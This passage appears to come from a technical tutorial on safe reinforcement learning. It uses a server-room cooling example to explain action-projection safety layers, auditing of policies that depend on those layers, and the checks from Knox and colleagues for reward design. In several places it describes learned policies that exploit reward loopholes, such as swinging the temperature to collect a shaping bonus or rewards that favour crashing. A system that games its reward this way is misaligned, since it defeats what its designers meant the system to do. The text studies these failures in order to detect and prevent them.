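Projection changes the proposed action least, which saves electricity. Without a disturbance, it uses 4.6 kWh and the room is at 26.8 °C on the next step, while full cooling uses 7 kWh and brings the room to 26.0 °C. But projection also leaves the room close to its temperature limit. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could quickly leave very few safe actions, and that small rounding errors sometimes left the optimization without a solution. A projection layer therefore needs a failsafe action.

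### Calculating a projection for harder systems

The room's limit converts directly into a limit on the action. But a limit on a drone's position restricts the thrust only through the equations of motion, so the layer has to compute that restriction at every step. Engineers mostly use barrier functions or predictive filters for this.

With a barrier function h, the layer takes the proposal and outputs the closest û that meets the barrier condition from the previous section. At 26.5 °C, with an error margin of 0.2 and κ = 1, the condition requires û ≤ 0.3, the same limit as before. With κ = 0.5, which makes the system approach the boundary more slowly, it requires û ≤ 0.05, so the layer reduces the proposal of +0.5 to 0.05 instead of 0.3. The value of κ belongs in the audit because it changes what the plant does even in states far from danger.

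If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the search is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. Finding a suitable h is harder. Krasowski and colleagues note that the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and that moving obstacles make it more difficult.

A predictive filter instead accepts an action only if it can find a plan of further actions that keeps the system safe and, within a fixed number of steps, brings it into a set of states where a known controller can hold it indefinitely. The filter executes that action and plans again at the next step. If it finds no new plan, it continues with the previous one.

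In the server room, the thermostat rule u = 0.5 · (24 − x) can keep the room between 23 and 25 °C, so that range can be the target. The backup plan is full cooling until the room reaches it. In the worst case, full cooling lowers the temperature by only 0.3 °C per step, because the disturbance adds 0.2. If the filter allows +0.3 at 26.5 °C, the room could reach 27.0 °C and then need seven steps to get back to 25 °C. A filter that plans eight steps ahead can therefore allow +0.3, but one that plans only six steps ahead has to change it to −0.2, although +0.3 is safe. Planning fewer steps ahead uses more electricity here but takes less computing time.

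### What the training data record after an intervention

Reinforcement learning improves a policy from records of the form (state, action, next state, reward). When the proposed and executed actions differ, the designer has to choose which one to record. Suppose the room is at 26.5 °C, the layer projects the proposed action of +0.5 to +0.3, and the room reaches 26.8 °C with zero disturbance. Krasowski and colleagues list four options for the record, where r is the reward and p is a penalty for the intervention.

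| What the record contains | Record |
|---|---|
| The proposal | (26.5, +0.5, 26.8, r) |
| The proposal, with a penalty | (26.5, +0.5, 26.8, r − p) |
| The executed action | (26.5, +0.3, 26.8, r) |
| Both | (26.5, +0.5, 26.8, r − p) and (26.5, +0.3, 26.8, r) |

Recording the executed action, +0.3, seems most accurate because that action warmed the room. Off-policy algorithms can learn from it even though the current policy did not produce it, but on-policy algorithms assume that the current policy produced every recorded action.

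The penalty is part of the written reward. If the designers document the formula for energy and warmth but leave out p, an auditor will check a different formula from the one that trained the policy.

### How the methods performed in a benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods in two simulations. In one, the policy had to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, it had to keep a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, hovering at a set point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. They used five standard learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO in a continuous and a discrete version) and ten random seeds for each configuration. Every method used the same invariant set, so differences in the results came from how the layer changed the actions, not from how well it recognized unsafe ones.

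No policy with an enforcement layer left the safe set. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward across the five algorithms and was the easiest method to implement for continuous actions.

The ranking varied by algorithm. The table gives the mean reward over 30 test episodes for quadrotor policies whose training recorded the proposal without a penalty. Values closer to zero are better.

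| Learning algorithm | No layer | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Among the layers, projection did best with continuous PPO and masking did best with TD3, though some of the gaps are small compared with the spread between episodes. Without a layer, the violation rate was 0.94 with continuous PPO, 0.95 with TD3 and zero with discrete PPO. Adding a layer to discrete PPO therefore did not measurably improve safety in the test, and projection and masking lowered the reward.

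Replacement also needed fewer interventions. With SAC, the projection layer altered 52% of the proposals and the replacement layer 5%.

Adding a penalty for each intervention improved the average results further. With discrete PPO and projection, it raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the share of altered proposals from 46% to 2%. But with TD3 and random replacement, the reward fell from −0.19 to −0.21.

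Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one worked badly for the on-policy algorithm. With discrete PPO and random replacement, it raised the share of the trained policy's proposals that the layer altered from 2% to 82%. With TD3, which is off-policy, it lowered that share from 12% to 7%.

In both tasks, a small system must stay near one point, and Krasowski and colleagues call for harder benchmarks before stronger claims are made. Comparisons with unprotected policies also need care. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code. They found that some studies had given the safe method easier starting conditions or tuned settings only for that method. Some had also made the unprotected policy learn to recover from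 events such as a crash, which would have ended a real run. After they corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

### Action aliasing

At 26.5 °C, a projection layer changes the actions +0.31, +0.4 and +0.5 to +0.3. All three then lead to the same next temperature and reward, so the training data doesn't show that +0.31 was closer to safe than +0.5. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

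With several actions, projection removes only part of the information. In the example with two cooling units, the proposals (+0.4, +0.2) and (+0.3, +0.1) both become (+0.25, +0.05). Projection preserves the 0.2 difference between the units but not the amount by which their total exceeded the limit. In general, it removes information about how far a proposal lies from the safe set, measured perpendicular to the set's boundary.

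This matters because many algorithms train a policy using a second network, the critic, which estimates the return q(x,u) from taking action u in state x. They shift the policy's output in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. With a projection layer, q at 26.5 °C is the same for every u between +0.3 and +0.5, so an accurate critic's estimate doesn't rise as u falls from +0.5 to +0.3. The policy's output can therefore stay at +0.5 even if the best action is −0.1.

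Replacement has a similar effect because every unsafe proposal leads to the same failsafe action or the same random draw. But if the failsafe action scores badly, the critic can at least learn that unsafe proposals as a group are worse than safe ones.

### The layer as part of the environment or part of the policy

Engineers can treat the projection as part of the environment. During training, an action of +0.5 then sometimes has the effect of +0.3 on the room, and the training algorithm needs no modification. Alternatively, they can make the projection the final stage of the policy, so that training accounts for how it changes the action. In operation, both arrangements can send the same action to the plant.

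Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the safety layer is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. The choice also doesn't affect training updates for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and use a critic that evaluates only states. In tests with A2C, one such algorithm, the two arrangements gave the same results.

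The arrangements differ for algorithms such as TD3, which learn a single action for each state and use a critic that judges actions. When the projection is part of the policy, the update follows the chain rule:

dq/dθ = (dq/du_exec) · (du_exec/du) · (du/dθ)

Here θ is the network's weights, u is the proposal and u_exec is the executed action. At 26.5 °C, u_exec stays at +0.3 for any proposal above +0.3, so the middle factor is zero and so is the whole update. With two cooling units, only the part of the update that would change the total becomes zero.

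When the projection is part of the environment, the update relies on the critic's slope, which is exactly zero only if the critic is perfect. Markgraf and colleagues argue that a real critic's errors can let training continue where a perfect critic would stall it. They expected aliasing to do more harm when the projection is part of the policy, and their experiments mostly confirmed this.

#### Remedies

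The usual remedy in the environment is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

p = w · (u − u_exec)²

For the room at 26.5 °C, the penalty is 0.04w for a proposal of +0.5, 0.01w for +0.4 and zero for anything up to +0.3. The critic now has a slope that leads back to the safe range.

A reward penalty does not help when the projection is inside the policy, because the zero in the chain rule remains. One existing remedy adds the squared correction to the training loss. This moves proposals back only to the edge of the safe range, because the correction is zero inside it. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a separate critic to predict all future corrections. At 26.5 °C, such a critic could steer the policy toward +0.1 rather than +0.3 if the warmer choice tends to lead to corrections later.

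They tested the remedies on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot navigating around obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. The building, which resembles the server room, must stay between 18 and 24 °C, and the reward falls as electricity costs and the distance from a set temperature rise. The table gives mean returns for TD3, with the last two columns using the best of four penalty weights. Higher returns, closer to zero, are better.

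| Task | In the environment | In the policy | In the environment, with penalty | In the policy, with the better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the layer in the environment did better than the layer in the policy on every task except the pendulum. With a remedy, the layer in the policy did as well or better. But training with the layer in the policy took about 4 to 12 times as long, because calculating the middle factor of the chain rule takes a lot of computation. Each average covers only seven training runs and the results varied widely, so small differences between columns mean little.

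The penalty lowered the return on the pendulum and the building, even though the average result that Krasowski and colleagues reported was favourable. On the building, a weight of 0.1 cut interventions from 17.2 to 3.1 per test episode, and a weight of 1 cut them to zero. But the return fell from −16.1 to −18.7 with the smaller weight and to −23.1 with the larger one, because the policy had learned to stay away from the limit by using more electricity or reducing comfort. A penalty also does not guarantee that a policy will learn to propose safe actions. On the obstacle task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, a weight of 2 raised interventions from 84 to 97.

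### Whether a policy is safe without its layer

Two different policies for the server room can behave identically behind a projection layer. Policy A proposes +0.5 at every temperature, while policy B proposes +0.5 up to 26.3 °C and 26.8 − x above that. The layer reduces A's proposals above 26.3 °C to 26.8 − x, so both policies warm the room to about 26.8 °C and hold it between 26.6 and 27.0 °C. They earn the same return and produce the same logs of temperatures and executed actions.

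If the enforcement layer stops working while the room is at 26.8 °C, Policy B continues as before. Under Policy A, the room reaches at least 27.1 °C within five minutes and, if the disturbances average out, about 32.8 °C within an hour. Policy A depends on the enforcement layer, and an auditor can see this only in the log of proposed actions.

Training can easily produce a policy like A. With λ = 1, a step at 26.8 °C scores −6.4 and a step at 25 °C scores −10, so the reward favors holding the room at its limit. It does not favor B over A, and "always +0.5" is a simple function for a network to learn. Adding a penalty for corrections makes B score higher than A, because A is corrected on nearly every step and B never is.

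Replacing unsafe proposals with full cooling also breaks the tie. Without disturbances, the room would then alternate between 26.0 and 26.5 °C under Policy A, which would earn an average of −7.5 per step, while Policy B would still earn −6.4. This may be one reason replacement layers in the benchmark intervened less often than projection layers.

Hamilton and colleagues tested whether such dependence forms by training 880 policies with PPO and SAC, using ten random seeds per configuration. They varied the type of enforcement layer and what the training data recorded about its interventions, and trained some policies with no layer for comparison. Some layers replaced the policy's action with a failsafe action from a backup controller, while others used barrier functions to change the action only as much as necessary. The layers also differed in whether engineers had calculated the safe set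 beforehand or the layer found it by simulating the backup controller.

After training, Hamilton and colleagues froze each policy and tested it 100 times, both with the enforcement layer and without it. They concluded that training with a layer always carries a risk that the policy will come to depend on it. Switching to a backup controller, with a safe set calculated beforehand, helped learning most. That agrees with the good results for replacement in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, although the tasks and code differed. Hamilton and colleagues also found that PPO, the on-policy algorithm, benefited more from training with a layer than SAC did, and that a well-defined reward was essential for success.

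The intervention counts in Markgraf and colleagues suggest how heavily a policy can depend on the layer for safe control. On the quadrotor task, a policy trained using TD3, with the layer in the environment, was safe in every test but needed an average of 194 interventions per episode. A penalty with a weight of 2 reduced this to 46.

These counts do not show what would happen without the layer. A run with no interventions would have been just as safe without it. If the layer intervened even once, the policy alone might have corrected itself a step later, or it might have continued in the wrong direction as Policy A does. The layer may also have rejected a safe action. Running the policy in a simulator without the layer would show what happens in these cases.

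### Which system the auditor assessed

An auditor could truthfully report that the room never exceeded 27 °C in tests of Policy A. A reader who attributes this to the policy alone might reuse the network in another building with a different layer or none. The auditor should therefore state whether the assessment covered the policy alone or the policy with its layer. If the layer was included, the auditor should also give its version and settings, including κ, the error margin and the failsafe action.

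If the projection is the last stage of the policy, an exported copy may or may not include it, and the file name may not show which. The auditor can check by giving the exported policy a state near the limit where the original network is known to propose an unsafe action, and seeing which action it outputs.

The safety claim for the combined system depends on the proof behind the action limit and on code that applies the limit correctly. The auditor can test that code without the trained policy by giving it deliberately bad proposals, such as +0.5 at 27 °C. The auditor also needs to know what happens if the layer crashes. If the plant then accepts proposals directly, Policy A overheats the room, but if the plant switches to the thermostat rule, the room can cool down without the policy or the layer. The policy's quality still affects the electricity bill and how often the layer has to intervene,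 which operators can monitor later.

Assessing the policy alone requires testing it without the layer, and the conclusions apply only to the conditions tested. They may also stop holding if the limit changes. If the operators lower the ceiling from 27 to 26 °C, the rule becomes u ≤ 25.8 − x. Policy B, which never needed an intervention under the old rule, still proposes +0.5 at 25.8 °C. The layer now has to limit its action, as it does Policy A's, even though the network has not changed.

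## Writing the reward so that others can check it

Action limits leave the policy a wide choice. In the server room, they permit every temperature from 18 to 27 °C, and the reward determines which of those temperatures training favours. Other people can check the reward before training starts only if its designers have written down everything that goes into a score.

### What a complete definition contains

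A complete reward definition gives the formula, which for the room is r(x) = −[10 − 3(x − 25)] − λ · max(0, x − 25), and also states where each number comes from, how long a step lasts and when the scoring stops. The formula alone is not enough to calculate a return.

| Item | Server room |
|---|---|
| Energy term | Cooling plant's electricity use in kWh, from its meter; −1 point per kWh |
| Warmth term | Degrees above 25 °C, from the room thermometer; −λ points per degree per step |
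| Step length | Five minutes |
| Discount factor | γ = 0.99 |
| Termination | None; simulated runs stop after 100 steps for convenience |
| Shaping reward | None |
| Penalty for interventions | None |

Changing the step length changes the effect of λ. If engineers halve the step to 2.5 minutes, each degree of warmth saves 1.5 kWh per step instead of 3, while the penalty per step stays at λ. With λ = 2, an extra degree adds 1 point per five-minute step but subtracts 0.5 points per 2.5-minute step, so the same formula favours a hot room in the first case and a cool room in the second.

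The termination rule can matter even more. Suppose the engineers train without an enforcement layer, and the simulator ends a run as soon as the room leaves the safe set. Every step has a negative score, so ending early raises the return. With λ = 4, a policy that warms the room by 0.5 °C per step from 25 °C scores −55 before the run ends at 27.5 °C, whereas holding 25 °C for 100 steps scores −1000. Training would favour overheating the room as fast as possible, and an auditor could not tell this from the formula alone.

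With γ = 0.99, losing one point now to avoid losing two points twelve hours later lowers the discounted return but raises the undiscounted sum, so designers should state in the reward definition which of the two they mean.

Measurement errors affect the score. If the thermometer reads 0.4 °C low, the warmth penalty begins only when the true temperature exceeds 25.4 °C. With λ = 4, this error alone moves the best steady temperature up to 25.4 °C and raises the best steady score per step from −10 to −8.8.

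Published work often omits the reward, discount factor, termination conditions or step length. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) studied ten papers closely and found that only one fully described all four. They had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

### Keeping shaping apart from outcomes

A policy that rarely receives an informative reward learns slowly, so designers often add a shaping reward to guide it toward good behaviour along the way. Knox and colleagues warn against mixing this guidance with the measurement of outcomes, and advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

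Suppose the designers of the cooling policy add a bonus of one point for every step that brings the room at least 0.3 °C closer to 25 °C. With λ = 4, holding 25 °C scores −10 per step. A policy that swings between 25.0 and 25.4 °C averages −10.2 per step without the bonus. It earns the bonus on every second step, which raises its average to −9.7, so it now scores higher than the steady policy.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designers assign every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following reward to each step from state s to state s′:

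F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the room, they could choose Φ(x) = −|x − 25|, which is highest at 25 °C. Moving from 25.0 to 25.4 °C then adds 0.99 · (−0.4) − 0 = −0.396. Moving back adds 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, but this comes one step later and is discounted to 0.99 · 0.4 = 0.396, so the swing gains nothing overall.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

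(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

because Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the general sum, which after T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state. Shaping therefore shifts all returns by the same amount, and the best policies stay the best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the order of all the other policies stays the same too.

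Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this result in 1999. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other shaping reward that depends only on the transition preserves the best policies in every task. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but its designers have to show that it is.

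*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this guarantee can fail if runs end in states with different potentials, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then differs between policies and can change which one is best. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Server-room runs stop after 100 steps, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so without the remedy a run that stops at 27 °C would keep a shaping reward of −0.73, while a run that stops at 25 °C would keep none. This difference is small, but a potential a hundred times larger would distort the comparison between policies.

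Setting the terminal potential to zero can give a step that ends the run in failure a larger shaping reward than a step towards the goal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* analyses a navigation task in which stepping into lava ends the run. The potential is minus the remaining distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while a step towards the goal earns at most 0.12. The discounted sum of shaping rewards over a whole run is the same whether it ends in lava or at the goal, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But during training, an algorithm that has not yet learned the long-term consequences could favour stepping into the lava for a while because the immediate reward is larger.

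Later methods extend the idea, but not always successfully. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and a 2022 finding that the conversion can change the best policy. An auditor who reads that a shaping reward is "potential-based" should therefore check its formula and its value at the end of a run.

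A penalty for interventions, like those in the previous section, is generally not potential-based, so the reward definition should list it separately. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the return both with and without shaping.

### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a person can apply to a reward regardless of the learning algorithm. The examples in the right-hand column are from the server room.

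| Check | What it looks for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about behaviour, with no guarantee that they are harmless | A bonus for each move towards 25 °C |
| Preference orderings | Outcomes that people and the reward rank differently | A hot room scores higher than a cool one |
| Indifference points | A tolerance for risk that people would reject | A small energy saving outweighs a serious risk of a shutdown |
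| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour by a trained policy that raises its score | Swinging the temperature to collect the bonus |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | Compressor wear |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Energy in kWh and the electricity bill |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until a trained policy looks good | Raising λ after every disappointing run |
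| Incomplete description | Missing details of the task | A value for λ without a step length |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the other four as a warning that the reward needs a closer look.

They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars, for example, to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight or overtake other vehicles. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that the team studied closely, and none of those eight separated its shaping terms from its outcome terms or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

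To look for a loophole, the auditor takes a recorded run that shows the undesirable behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return of both runs. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. For the swinging cooling policy, the edited run holds 25 °C and scores −10 per step, while the original scores −9.7 because of the bonus.

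Redundant terms are not always safe to delete. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both count damage to the car, but only the collision penalty covers injured people, and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, and then removing the last part.

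All eight research groups that described their design process said they had chosen weights by trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained policy satisfied them. The resulting weights may suit only the algorithm and training time used during tuning, and the reward may have unknown effects elsewhere. Knox and colleagues accept the practice for a separate shaping reward, and when watching a policy teaches the designers something new about what they want.

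### Comparing two outcomes

People find it hard to give a drive a numerical score, but they can often say which of two drives is better. A reward passes the preference-ordering check if

A is worse than B exactly when G(A) < G(B)

where G is the return of a whole run. A single pair that violates this reveals a flaw, and the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer the lower-scoring outcome.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the ten papers they studied closely, nine gave rewards that allowed the comparison, and in seven of those the car that crashed scored higher.

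One of the seven was the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave one point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h gained, and it subtracted 0.00002 points for total crash damage and 2 for fully leaving the lane. A reader can find the fault without a training run by comparing two cars on a 1 km route. A car that reaches 60 km/h, then fully leaves its lane and crashes halfway, scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while a parked car scores 0.

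The team had to assume speeds and route lengths where the papers gave none, but expected other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody. The review covers research papers, so its figures do not cover the rewards companies use for cars on public roads.

### Choosing λ for the server room

The same check takes a few lines for the cooling policy. Suppose the operators prefer a room at 25 °C to one at 27 °C. Both temperatures are within the action limits' safe range, so the enforcement layer allows either. A step at 25 °C scores −10, and a step at 27 °C scores −4 − 2λ. Over 100 steps, without discounting, the returns are as follows.

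| λ | Holding 25 °C | Holding 27 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1000 | −800 |
| 3 | −1000 | −1000 |
| 4 | −1000 | −1200 |

With λ = 2 the hot room scores 200 points more, so the reward fails the check. In practice, disturbances and the enforcement layer would keep the average closer to 26.8 °C, which scores −820, still higher than −1000.

The break-even value is the λ at which both temperatures score the same:

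−4 − 2λ = −10, so λ = 3

At this value the penalty for one degree equals the 3 kWh that the degree saves. Above 25 °C the formula simplifies to

r(x) = −10 + (3 − λ)(x − 25)

which is a straight line. If λ is below 3, the best temperature is the highest one the limits allow, and if λ is above 3, it is 25 °C. The designers cannot get a compromise of 26 °C by adjusting λ. They would need a penalty that grows faster than the temperature, such as 1.5 · (x − 25)². A step then scores −10 at 25 °C, −8.5 at 26 °C and −10 at 27 °C.

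The break-even value also depends on the plant. If each degree saves 4.5 kWh in hot weather, the break-even value rises to 4.5, and λ = 4 favours the hot room again. The designers should therefore record how they measured the saving per degree, so that someone can repeat the calculation when the plant or the season changes.

Because the energy term is in kWh, the operators can judge λ without knowing any reinforcement learning. At an invented price of $0.20 per kWh, λ = 3 means they would pay $0.60 to keep the room one degree cooler for five minutes. Knox and colleagues suggest writing whole rewards in money, which removes the need for weights between terms with different units. Even small reductions in the risk of death can be priced, and the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life to weigh them in 2020. A price still depends on whose willingness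 to pay counts, so people can dispute the values chosen.

### The risk that a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still accept far too many crashes. To measure its tolerance, Knox and colleagues take three outcomes, where A is worse than B and B is worse than C. B is a safe default, C is a gamble that succeeds, and A is the same gamble when it fails. They then find the probability of success p at which the default and the gamble have the same expected return:

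G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

so

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

If the gamble succeeds with probability greater than p, taking it scores better than the default. People can compare p, the indifference point, with the risk they would accept themselves.

One of the two driving rewards that had passed the ordering check was for crossing an intersection. It gave −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues calculated returns of −10.1 for a crash halfway, −1 for staying parked until time ran out, and 0.8 for a successful crossing. The indifference point is

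p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

At this point a car makes about five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, and a crash happens halfway through one, so the car travels about 0.11 km per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores better than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues compared such distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than their estimate for a drunk 16- to 17-year-old. Even under the most cautious reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would still have scored better by driving than by staying parked. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, since it multiplies their ordinary crash rate by 37, but an error in it could hardly explain so large a gap.

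The appendix gives enough detail for readers to check these calculations. For the most cautious reward, it lists a crash return of −515.71, which would give p = 0.82 rather than the published 0.9617. The reward's formula gives about −2,342, which matches the published p, so −515.71 is probably a misprint. A reader can find the error only because the paper includes the reward's terms, the speed and the length of the route.

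The same method can set a penalty for the server room. Suppose the operators decide that they can live with a hot room and choose λ = 2, but they worry that a heat spike could shut down the servers. Running at 27 °C for 100 steps gains 200 points over 25 °C. The designers add a penalty of 10,000 points for a shutdown at the end of such a run, so the three returns are −10,800, −1000 and −800, and

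p = (−1000 + 10,800) / (−800 + 10,800) = 0.98

The reward therefore makes one shutdown in 50 runs acceptable, or about one every 17 days, since each run lasts 8 hours and 20 minutes. The tolerated risk per run is 200 divided by the penalty. To tolerate only one shutdown a year, the designers would need a penalty of about 210,000 points.

### Do heavy penalties stop a policy from learning?

Researchers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. A policy early in training crashes often, so under a heavy penalty the algorithm may correctly learn that staying parked is better than driving with its current policy. The car then never gathers the experience it needs to improve.

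Knox and colleagues reply that designers can deal with this without changing the definition of good driving, either by starting training from a policy that already drives reasonably well or by adding a separate shaping reward that follows the known rules. They also point out that a low penalty does not solve the problem for long, because whether a penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how good the current policy is. The penalty would have to rise as the policy improves.

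They propose fixing the outcome reward at a level of risk that people accept, and using shaping to weaken the collision penalty early in training. The penalty then grows to its true weight, at which point the shaping is gone and the policy trains on the real reward. The 2022 work that found the fault in the conversion method similarly reduces its shaping rewards to zero by the end of training.

The reply shows that a lenient outcome reward is not the only way to get a policy moving, but Knox and colleagues did not test whether the alternatives work well for driving. They list such an experiment among the directions for future research.

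### Later reviews and automated checks

The problems persisted in later research. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving papers they reviewed simply added up the terms for safety, progress and comfort, and others tuned the weights by hand. Nine papers had no term for comfort. Many gave the same penalty for every collision, whether the car scraped something at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed.

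Abouelazm and colleagues discuss ranking rules by priority instead of weighting them. For the server room, "stay at or below 25 °C" could rank above "save energy", so no energy saving could justify exceeding 25 °C. This removes λ, but the policy would then use any amount of electricity to avoid a reading of 25.1 °C.

They found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards other than the eight manual checks, which they consider hard to carry out in a task as complex as driving. Parts of the work can be automated, however. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of preference orderings into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several runs, and a program ranks the same runs by their returns. Without ties, the score is

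σ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q is the number on which they disagree. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose an operator ranks four steady temperatures, from best to worst, as 25, 26, 24 and 27 °C. This gives six pairs.

| λ | Ranking by the reward (°C) | Agree | Disagree | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27, 26, 25, 24 | 2 | 4 | −0.33 |
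| 4 | 25, 26, 27, 24 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 25, 26, 24, 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

With λ = 4 the reward still ranks 27 °C above 24 °C, which the comparison of 25 and 27 °C did not reveal. The best temperature is 25 °C for both λ = 4 and λ = 5, so the difference matters mainly for a policy that has not learned to reach that temperature. The score does not measure how serious a disagreement is, so a reward that ranked one catastrophe above normal operation could still score close to 1 if it ranked hundreds of minor pairs correctly.

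Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in a task that never ends, potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if and only if all the runs start from the same distribution of states. Ranking a day that began at 22 °C against one that began at 26 °C may therefore give a different result after shaping.

In a test of the score, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between rewards for a small simulated task. With access to the score, they chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often, and 82% preferred having it to seeing the reward functions alone. This is early evidence that the score helps people choose, because the test had only 11 participants and one task.

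A program can also save computing time by using the score to filter rewards before training. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes many candidate rewards for a racing game, and the system trains policies only on those that agree best with stored preferences. A second model then compares recordings of the trained policies, and a person comments on the best one. Most of the stored preferences come from the second model, so a high score shows agreement with that model more than with people.

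Language models cannot yet reliably replace a careful reward designer. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway driving. Even with an extremely detailed description of the goal, the model often wrote a reward no better aligned with that goal than the one it wrote without a description.

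Their own method uses language models to propose a few measurable features, then finds the weights by asking for preferences between imagined outcomes, which need not be physically possible. For the server room, an operator might have to choose between 1000 kWh with no extra warmth and 900 kWh with 25 degree-steps above 25 °C. Choosing the cooler room implies that 25λ is more than 100, so λ must be greater than 4. If the operator would accept the 25 degree-steps to bring the total down to 800 kWh, λ must be less than 8.

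This method produced better-aligned rewards than asking a language model to write them directly. The tests used preferences from a known reward or a language model, so they don't show how well the method works with people who are tired, inconsistent or in disagreement with one another. The resulting reward is still useful to an auditor because it is a sum of named terms with visible weights, and all eight checks apply to it.

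Preferences can also correct an existing hand-written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this by comparing whole runs. But a preference for one day of cooling over another does not show which of the 288 steps made the difference.

### Recording the reward and its changes

A reward that passes these checks today may fail them after the plant, the sensors or the weights change. Gilbert and colleagues propose a Reward Report, a six-section document that designers keep updating after deployment.

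The system details section lists the organisation responsible, the dates when the reward was in force and a contact person. The optimization intent section covers the goal, the metrics in the reward, the metrics that people monitor outside it and any known cases of reward hacking. For the server room, this section would record that the reward measures energy and warmth, and that engineers monitor compressor starts separately. The institutional interface section covers the people the system affects and how they can contest its decisions.

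The implementation section explains where each reward term came from, how the designers scaled the terms, how the sensors measure them and how the policy learns. It would include λ = 4, the break-even value of 3 and the measurements behind the saving of 3 kWh per degree. The evaluation section reports tests and how far their results apply to the real system. The system maintenance section schedules reviews of the report and lists events that should trigger an earlier review, such as a new rack of servers or a measured saving of more than 4 kWh per degree.

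The system maintenance section also contains the change log, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from other machine learning documentation. An entry for the server room might record that the designers raised λ from 2 to 4 because 100 steps at 27 °C scored 200 points more than 100 steps at 25 °C. A reader could repeat that calculation. If the entry recorded only that a trained policy looked better with λ = 4, it would suggest trial-and-error design.

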